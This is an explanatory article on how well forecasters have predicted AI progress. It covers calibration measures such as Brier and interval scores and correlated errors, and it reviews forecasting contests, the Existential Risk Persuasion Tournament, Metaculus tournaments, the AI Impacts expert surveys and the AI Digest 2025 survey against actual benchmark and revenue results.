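# Miscalibrated forecasts of AI progress and their effects on deployment and governance

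## What calibration means for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are predictions about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by some date, how many people will use them, and how they will affect the economy and public safety. AI researchers make these forecasts in surveys, companies make them when planning products and safeguards, and many amateurs and professionals make them on public platforms such as Metaculus. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, some model how much computing power developers will have for training, and many rely on judgement alone. Their forecasts inform decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to release a model or when a law should begin to apply.

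Many forecasters now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner than they did a few years ago. AGI is roughly an AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that the median forecast on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. This revision suggests that the earlier forecasts were too late, but it doesn't prove it, since in early 2026 there was still no outcome to compare either forecast with.

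### The claim under test

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue that researchers underestimate how fast AI will progress in the near term, that organisations decide what to deploy based on those expectations, and that regulators assume AI will advance gradually and predictably. They say this creates a persistent gap between when a dangerous capability appears and when adequate safeguards are ready.

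Almost all of Grey and Segerie's evidence is about researchers and other forecasters. They cite a contest in which forecasters greatly underestimated 2022 test scores, a 2022 survey of machine-learning experts, and sudden jumps in scores on two hard tests at the end of 2024. They also make claims about organisations and regulators, but they name no release decision that rested on a forecast of slow progress and no law that assumes gradual progress. Those claims may still be true, but they need separate evidence, because a company can ignore published forecasts and go by what it sees in its own unreleased models, and a legislature can write a slow-moving law for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

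Grey and Segerie discuss this claim under the heading "Unpredictability", but if forecasters always underestimate the speed of progress, the direction of their error is predictable, and a planner could correct for it by moving every date earlier. If progress is hard to predict in both directions, moving the dates will not help, and the planner needs wider ranges instead.

### Calibration, accuracy and two kinds of error

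Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to the outcomes. The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

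Suppose two forecasters assign probabilities to the same twenty events, ten of which occur. The first gives every event a 50% chance. The second gives ten events a 90% chance, and nine of them occur; she gives the other ten a 10% chance, and one occurs. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has 0.09, where lower is better, because the second could tell likely events from unlikely ones. The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is p and reports f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f equals p.

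Many questions about AI have a number or a date as the answer, and forecasters usually answer them with a range. An 80% interval runs from the forecaster's 10th percentile to the 90th. The coverage test is a count of how many outcomes fell inside their intervals. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) says that, over time, an interval of a given percentage should contain roughly that percentage of outcomes. For 80% intervals, about eight in ten outcomes should fall inside, one in ten below, and one in ten above.

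*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), a guide by epidemiologists to scoring forecasts, calls a forecaster overconfident when the forecaster's intervals are too narrow to contain the share of outcomes they should. The missed outcomes may fall above or below the intervals. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of language models as forecasters, found a clear case of overconfidence when it asked models for 90% intervals on numerical questions. Even the best model's intervals, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained 79.1% of the outcomes, and the worst model's contained 61.5%.

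Directional bias is a tendency to miss in the same direction. One easy measure is the share of forecasts whose median was higher than the real figure, which *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions* (2020) used. For an unbiased forecaster, this share should be near one half.

### A worked example

Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Martin, predict the best score any AI model will reach on each of ten benchmarks by the end of the year. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, here from 0 to 100.

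| Benchmark | Actual score | Ruth's median | Ruth's 80% interval | Martin's median | Martin's 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 50 | 30–70 | 58 | 53–63 |
| 2 | 45 | 35 | 15–55 | 54 | 49–59 |
| 3 | 71 | 48 | 28–68 | 60 | 55–65 |
| 4 | 80 | 66 | 46–86 | 83 | 78–88 |
| 5 | 38 | 30 | 10–50 | 47 | 42–52 |
| 6 | 55 | 44 | 24–64 | 46 | 41–51 |
| 7 | 67 | 59 | 39–79 | 64 | 59–69 |
| 8 | 74 | 51 | 31–71 | 85 | 80–90 |
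| 9 | 50 | 40 | 20–60 | 53 | 48–58 |
| 10 | 59 | 46 | 26–66 | 49 | 44–54 |

Ruth passes the coverage test exactly, with eight of the ten scores inside her intervals. But all ten scores were above her median forecasts, by 13 points on average, and the two outside her intervals were both on the high side. Her forecasts are biased low, which a check of coverage alone would miss.

Martin's medians are too low five times and too high five times, and his average error is close to zero. But he is overconfident, because only four of the ten scores lie inside his intervals. Of his six misses, three are too high and three are too low.

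Good calibration on one test does not make someone a good forecaster. The interval score, a common measure for intervals, is the width of the range plus a penalty for each miss. For 80% intervals, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the outcome fell outside the range. Lower scores are better. Ruth averages 46 and Martin 39, so Martin does better despite his poor coverage, because his medians are much closer to the outcomes.

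The remedies differ too. If Martin doubles the width of his ranges, eight of the ten scores fall inside and his interval score drops to 22. Wider ranges would catch Ruth's two misses but leave every median too low, and what she needs is to add about 13 points to all her numbers. (Both corrections use hindsight, of course. Whether last year's correction suits next year's forecasts is another matter.)

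Even with only ten forecasts each, these two records look like strong evidence of miscalibration. If Ruth were unbiased and the ten results independent, all ten would come in above her medians only once in 1,024 tries. If Martin were calibrated, he would get four or fewer hits about once in 157 tries. Seven hits would have been weak evidence against him, since a calibrated forecaster gets seven or fewer about a third of the time.

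### Why ten misses in one year are not ten pieces of evidence

Those odds hold only if the ten results are independent. Benchmark results from a single year are related, because the same few companies build the models and the same models are tested on all the benchmarks. If a new training method raises scores in mathematics, coding and computer use together, a forecaster who did not foresee it will guess too low on all three because of that one mistake.

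The size of the problem is easy to work out. Suppose that n forecast errors all have the same variance, s², and that every pair of them has correlation r. The variance of their average is then (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). With m independent errors it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent errors that would be just as informative about the average:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

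With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.6, the ten misses count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent misses.

Laboratory scientists also have to account for correlated measurements. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, a paper on heart-muscle cells, gives the example of 20 cells from each of 10 animals. If cells from the same animal correlate at 0.5, the 200 cells provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. As more measurements with the same correlation r are added, the number of independent measurements they are equivalent to approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.6, a hundred benchmarks would count as fewer than 1.7 independent ones. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for people. A large group of experts whose opinions are strongly correlated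 is not much more informative than one or two of them, so a survey of thousands of respondents who have all read the same papers may be less informative than its size suggests.

The chance that all ten errors are positive changes just as sharply. If each benchmark's error is its own random shock minus one shock common to all ten, and all eleven shocks are drawn from the same distribution, then any two errors correlate at 0.5. All ten errors are positive only if the common shock is the smallest of the eleven, which has a 1 in 11 chance. So an unbiased forecaster could get the result that looked like a one-in-a-thousand event for Ruth about once in eleven years, and could get ten negative errors equally often.

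Nobody has measured r directly, which would take many years of forecasts and results. Researchers have instead measured how closely scores on different benchmarks correlate across models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks, using 96 configurations of recent models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a figure of 0.56 from an earlier study of 29 models. For ten benchmarks, the formula gives effective counts of 1.2 and 1.7 at these two correlations.

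Correlations between scores are only a rough guide to correlations between forecast errors, which need not be as strong. Scores move together partly because newer models are better at nearly everything; in Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. A forecaster who had already allowed for steady improvement would have removed some of that shared movement from the errors. On the other hand, one person's errors across ten questions also reflect that person's general outlook, which would raise the correlation. A value of 0.6 is only a plausible illustration.

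Bosse and colleagues advise against formal statistical tests of calibration in most applied work, partly because forecast errors are often correlated. For AI, this means that after the first few benchmarks from one surprising year, more benchmarks from that year add little evidence of bias. Errors in the same direction across several years would be stronger evidence, as would errors on quantities that are not correlated with benchmark scores.

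### When an event comes before the median date

Forecasts of AI milestones often reach the public as a single year. That year is normally the median of the forecaster's distribution, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. So if forecasts are well calibrated, about half of the events should happen before their median dates, some of them long before.

Suppose a researcher in 2024 gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032, and it arrives in 2027. The five-year gap between the median date and the outcome doesn't show that the researcher is poorly calibrated, because the forecast gave a one-in-five chance of arrival by then. Judging calibration requires many events and the percentile of the forecast at which each one fell. Bosse and colleagues recommend plotting these percentiles, which spread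 evenly from 0 to 100 for a calibrated forecaster. If they cluster at the low end, events keep arriving sooner than the forecaster expects, which is directional bias. If they cluster at both ends, the forecaster's ranges are too narrow.

Forecasts of AI progress can wrongly look too slow when they are judged while some of the events are still to come. Suppose a researcher gives each of ten milestones a 20% chance of being reached by the end of 2027, with a median date at least five years later. If two are reached by then, the result matches the forecast. But anyone who looks only at those two will find that every milestone reached so far came at least five years ahead of the median, because the other eight are left out. A fair test compares the number of milestones reached by a date with the number that the forecaster's probabilities implied, and here both are two. Lists of things that AI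 did "years ahead of schedule" mislead in the same way unless they also count what has not happened yet.

An early arrival is still some evidence about the quality of a forecast. If the researcher had given the milestone only a 1% chance of arriving by 2027 and a colleague had given it 30%, its arrival by then would favour the colleague's forecast by thirty to one. One event cannot establish a frequency, but a result far in the tail of a forecaster's distribution is a good reason to trust that distribution less.

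Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can score forecasters on AGI, because it has not occurred, and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. It is also unclear whose forecasts to trust. AI researchers know the subject but mostly have no record as forecasters. The usual alternative is superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, who may know little about AI. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other, and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 the two groups still disagreed substantially after months of discussion. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that studies comparing AI systems with superforecasters often use the word for a group's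 pooled forecast. A claim that AI has reached "superforecaster level" may therefore refer to a group rather than an individual.

### Capability, diffusion and effect

A forecast can also look wrong because readers compare it with the wrong outcome. Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of a technology into three stages: a system with some capability exists, people put it to use in products and ordinary work, and that use begins to affect productivity, jobs or national security. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

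Capability is the easiest of these to forecast and score because benchmarks provide numerical results, but benchmarks become less useful as models improve. When researchers introduced MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, in 2020, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and many later models scored in the high 80s. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on AI testing, Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 widely used benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated. Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often than new ones, but the difference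 was not statistically significant.

Benchmark saturation distorts the track records of forecasters as well as models. If a forecaster predicts a score of 90% on a test with a maximum of 100%, the forecast can be at most ten points too low, however fast AI advances. Someone who always underestimates progress can therefore look well calibrated on old benchmarks.

Zhu's results are a reason not to treat forecasts about newer benchmarks that imitate paid work as forecasts about the economy. The four economic benchmarks in that study correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, and they did not form a separate factor in the main analysis. A second analysis, which predicted each benchmark from the rest, did better with several factors than with one, but that was also true of the academic benchmarks. Doing well on simulated office tasks shows that a model has a capability,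 but not that any office uses it. That depends on diffusion, the spread of a capability into actual use by people and organisations.

Diffusion has its own pace, and the precedents vary widely. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But when American factories adopted electric power, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues do not expect AI to repeat the older pattern exactly, since software spreads through the internet almost at once and capable systems might help with their own adoption. Still, reorganising a factory around a technology is much harder than signing up for a service, so a forecaster who correctly predicts how quickly people sign up for AI could still be badly wrong about how quickly businesses reorganise their work around it.

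The same forecasters can guess too high on one question and too low on another. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, scored her own survey predictions for 2025 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts of the 421 people who answered the same survey were close on most benchmarks, about half the true figure for revenue, and roughly three times too high for the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem.

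Which of these errors does harm depends on the decision. A dangerous capability can matter before many people have access to it, so a regulator concerned with biological weapons or hacking needs accurate forecasts of capability, and underestimating the pace of progress is harmful. A ministry that plans to retrain workers has more time, because it can watch what happens to jobs. If it treats a correct forecast of test scores as a forecast of unemployment, it may spend the money years too early.

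## Early tournaments and surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had built one of the benchmarks involved, created the contest that Grey and Segerie cite. In August 2021 he asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, what the best AI score would be on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems with free-form answers, and MMLU is the knowledge test in 57 subjects. Adversarial CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures altered to fool a model, and Something Something v2 requires a model to recognise actions in short videos. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, and the payment rule, like the Brier score, rewarded forecasters for stating the probabilities they believed.

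A year later, Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The MATH and MMLU scores lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The other two scores were nearer the edges than the middle, but in ranges to which the forecasters had assigned meaningful probability. On the image benchmark, which tests whether a model resists inputs designed to fool it, the forecasters had expected higher scores than models achieved.

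The best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to pass 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly bold, but it did so in 2022.

But the size of the miss depended on the exact deadline. Google researchers published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Steinhardt had set the deadline one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' mistake was to give almost no probability to a jump, even though jumps of this size had happened before. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

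Hypermind's software may have contributed to the error, since it capped how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant with a strong forecasting record, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result without the cap. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety's software had no such cap, and Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

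In July 2022, a few weeks after the Minerva result, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports the results. The best MATH score reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution and so slightly lower than he had expected. GPT-4's score on MMLU was at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd predicted slightly faster progress than he did and, by his reckoning, was slightly more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters had the same public evidence and an extra month of information, but they greatly underestimated progress on MMLU, where the result was again far outside their range. Their median in July had been 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

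Insiders at AI companies had access to some results that outside forecasters were trying to predict. One participant in the Hypermind contest reported staying out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the model was released.

Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts. In 2022 he had argued that the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind's forecasters, but his evidence was mostly his own surprise and colleagues' remarks. A year later he concluded that experts did fairly well when they wrote down numbers and had a small incentive to be right, and that their hallway remarks were a poor guide to how well they could forecast.

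### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison of experts and superforecasters, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. One of these questions involved QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

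| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The averages are simple means of the four rows. The institute's summary does not define the probability of a test score, but it most naturally means the chance that the best score would be at least as high as it turned out to be. On that reading, an unbiased forecaster's probabilities should average about 50%, so both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. Three of the four outcomes would still have been inside an 80% interval for the experts, but only one for the superforecasters.

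The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the four results are related. If they were independent, an unbiased forecaster would average 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about once in 25 tries, and 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about once in a thousand. If they were so closely correlated that they amounted to a single result, the chances would be about one in four and one in ten. The truth is somewhere in between, so the evidence of bias is fairly weak for the experts and a good deal stronger for the superforecasters.

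The Olympiad figure should also be given less weight. Participants forecast the year in which AI would first win a gold medal, so the question would still have been open in 2025 if AI had not won. The three benchmark questions had fixed dates and would have resolved regardless of the outcome. Without the Olympiad question, the averages rise to 30% for experts and 12.2% for superforecasters, but both groups still underestimated the pace of progress.

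Some of the superforecasters' errors came from not knowing what AI could already do. Steinhardt noticed that in the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, barely above the score Minerva reached at about the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. The AI experts ended with a median forecast of 80%.

In the same tournament, both groups erred in the other direction on climate technology, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, sixty times the actual amount.

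The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their lead on the AI questions may therefore reflect both knowledge of the subject and a general optimism about technology that happened to be right about AI. The tournament's results can't separate these two explanations. Across all the resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and the difference of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants was not statistically significant.

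Individuals in either group also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a good deal, but even the median did not beat the trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule of no change would have done badly on MATH, so this result offers little guidance on how to forecast benchmarks. It does show that a skilled forecaster's judgement added less than one might hope to a simple extrapolation of past data.

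### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, commissioned questions from Metaculus, with prize money and forecast periods from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Overall, a statistical test showed no evidence that outcomes were unevenly spread across the percentiles of the crowd's final forecasts, and there was no sign that the crowd tended to overestimate or underestimate progress.

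That result combined errors that cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts for economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too optimistic, but the errors were small enough to be consistent with no bias.

Prieto had doubts about reading this as AI advancing quickly on tests while the rest of the world responds slowly. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers posted in six months may depend mainly on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it. The finding about benchmarks is therefore more reliable, and it agrees with Steinhardt's contest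 and the 2022 tournament, although the three overlap in time and reflect some of the same surprises.

The crowd was also overconfident in at least one direction. When a forecast was too bullish, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the crowd had been calibrated, outcomes would have fallen between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th. The crowd's average score was 0.701, on a scale where zero is no better than treating every permitted value as equally likely. The average for all Metaculus questions of this type was 2.17. AI seems to have been harder to forecast than most topics on the site, or else the AI questions attracted less effort.

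Prieto also looked at an earlier, smaller set of questions, which a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had answered in late 2019 and early 2020. The forecasts on the 34 questions that had resolved showed no bias either.

### The Expert Surveys on Progress in AI

Tournaments attract people who like forecasting. To learn what ordinary AI researchers expect, most writers use the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts has led four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the 2016 survey.

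| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2022, Grace's team surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the team expanded the survey to six conferences and journals, inviting about 20,000 researchers, of whom 15% responded. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace describes several precautions, including a payment for taking part and an invitation that mentioned only "the future of AI progress". The team also compared the people who responded with those who did not. The largest relevant difference was that researchers with a first degree from Asia were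 only 84% as likely as average to respond, and this group expected human-level AI sooner. A representative sample would therefore have given somewhat earlier dates, whereas Sarma and colleagues' concern implies that it would have given later ones.

A bigger limitation is that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines might become smarter than people. Respondents spent about 15 minutes on the survey, and their pay did not depend on accuracy. In Steinhardt's terms, their answers are closer to the hallway remark than to the formal forecast.

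#### How answers become a date

No respondent ever said "2047". Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. Half of them, chosen at random, saw fixed probabilities and supplied the number of years until the milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half saw fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves:

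P(t) = (1/N) × Σ G(t; kᵢ, θᵢ)

Here P(t) is the survey's probability that the milestone is reached within t years, and N is the number of respondents. G is the cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards one. The parameters kᵢ and θᵢ set its shape for respondent i. The headline date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these choices mattered. A two-parameter curve generally cannot pass through three points, and some of the fits were poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Yet replacing the gamma curves with ones that matched every answer exactly hardly changed the overall result.

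The averaging mattered much more, because respondents disagreed deeply. Suppose half of them are sure that machines will do every job by 2050 and half are sure that it won't happen before 2200. The average curve rises to 50% in 2050 and stays there for 150 years, so a few changed minds could move the headline date by more than a century. Adamczewski found a similar split in the real answers about occupations, with one large cluster of researchers near 0% and another near 100% for the years 2080 and 2100. The average curve reached 20% in 2051 and 80% only in 2843. Because the curve is so flat, the 48-year drop in the occupations date between 2022 and 2023 may reflect only a modest change in opinion.

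#### Framing effects

The estimated time to a milestone could double depending on how the survey asked the question. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The raw answers differed in the same way. The median respondent in the first group gave the milestone a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent in the second gave it 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so differences between the people in each group cannot explain the gap.

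The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still and harder to explain. In all three surveys, the forecast date for occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for tasks. The survey described the task milestone as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the occupation milestone as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

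Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

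The survey also provided a third way to estimate when AI would reach human level. Respondents judged how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human level since they started working in it. Extrapolating that pace gave a median projection of 19 years, compared with 24 for every task and 93 for every occupation.

The gap between the two questions makes these forecasts seriously difficult to score. If machines meet both definitions in 2040, the researchers' forecast will have been seven years too late by one question and 76 years too late by the other. Adamczewski found that people report the tasks figure far more often. He prefers to pool the two questions and use the median respondent's probability for each year, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The experts disagreed widely, however. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter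 gave more than 60%.

#### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The predicted date by which AI could do every task barely changed from 2016 to 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey's wider sample does not explain the change, because respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the rest. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since among respondents given fixed probabilities, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in ten thousand times.

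Forecasts for nearer milestones moved much less. Respondents in both years gave dates for the same 32 specific tasks, and on average these dates moved only one year earlier, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. If ChatGPT had convinced researchers that they were underestimating AI progress across the board, the dates for specific tasks would probably have shifted more consistently. The results look more like a change in researchers' general feeling about the distant future.

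The fourth survey, from late 2024, had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, when some of the forecasts already looked dated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

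### Scoring the 39 milestones

Even if AI researchers in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code only around 2027, as is often claimed, that doesn't show that they underestimated the pace of AI progress. Grace and colleagues include the milestone in a chart, as simple Python code from a specification and examples, but their text gives no year for it.

GitHub put Copilot, an AI assistant that writes Python, on general sale in June 2022, while that year's survey was open. Whether Copilot met the milestone's exact wording is debatable, but it came close. Grace's team kept tasks from the 2016 survey on the list whether or not AI had already done them, and the gamma curve assigns no probability to dates before the survey, so even a milestone that AI has already reached gets a future date. A forecast of 2027 would mean that many respondents did not know what existing systems could do, or did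 not think that it counted. That would be a worrying mistake about the present by people who work in the field, rather than a case of progress arriving five years ahead of a forecast.

The surveys' best evidence that researchers have sometimes been too optimistic is that 15 of the 18 tasks on the 2016 list had later predicted dates in the more recent surveys than in the original one. But some of these tasks may have been done on time. If a task's original date had already passed by 2022, respondents to a new survey could only give a later one, even if AI could already do the task. Someone would have to check the tasks one by one to find out how many of the 15 original forecasts were too optimistic.

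It is too soon to sort the 39 tasks on the 2023 list fairly into early, on time and late, and Grace and colleagues do not do so. Respondents gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, but gave only several of them that chance by 2028. Most of the median dates are still ahead, so a count made at the end of 2026 could find mostly early arrivals even if the forecasts were good.

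A fairer score would compare the number of tasks feasible by then with the number the forecasts implied, which is the sum of the 39 curves' probabilities for that date. If those probabilities averaged 30%, for example, the implied number would be about twelve.

Someone would still have to decide which tasks are feasible, which is hard under the survey's definition. A task is feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wants to. A working demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task can also be feasible without one. If nobody has built a machine that assembles LEGO from the printed instructions, the reason may only be that no well-funded laboratory thought it worth a year's work.

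## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 compared with results

A forecast of a published number on a fixed date is much easier to score than a forecast of when a laboratory could get a machine to assemble LEGO. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts of the easier kind in a survey it ran with the AI Futures Project, the research group that later wrote the AI 2027 scenario. All the questions concerned the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people, including Cotra, answered some or all of it.

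### The AI Digest survey

Five of the questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored so that the code a model starts with gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python software projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests whether models can do simple jobs on an ordinary computer. FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The table gives the results as Epoch AI reports them. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

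| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

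The median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath and somewhat low for OSWorld. They were 20 points too low for Cybench and about half the actual figure for revenue. They were 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and also too high for public concern, which rose but stayed well below 1%.

Two of the benchmark results are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the year-end score isn't strictly comparable with the one respondents saw.

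The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% in the company's own tests when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 points above it among those who answered afterwards. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) pointed out in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that o3 had passed the first group's forecast for the end of 2025 before 2024 was over.

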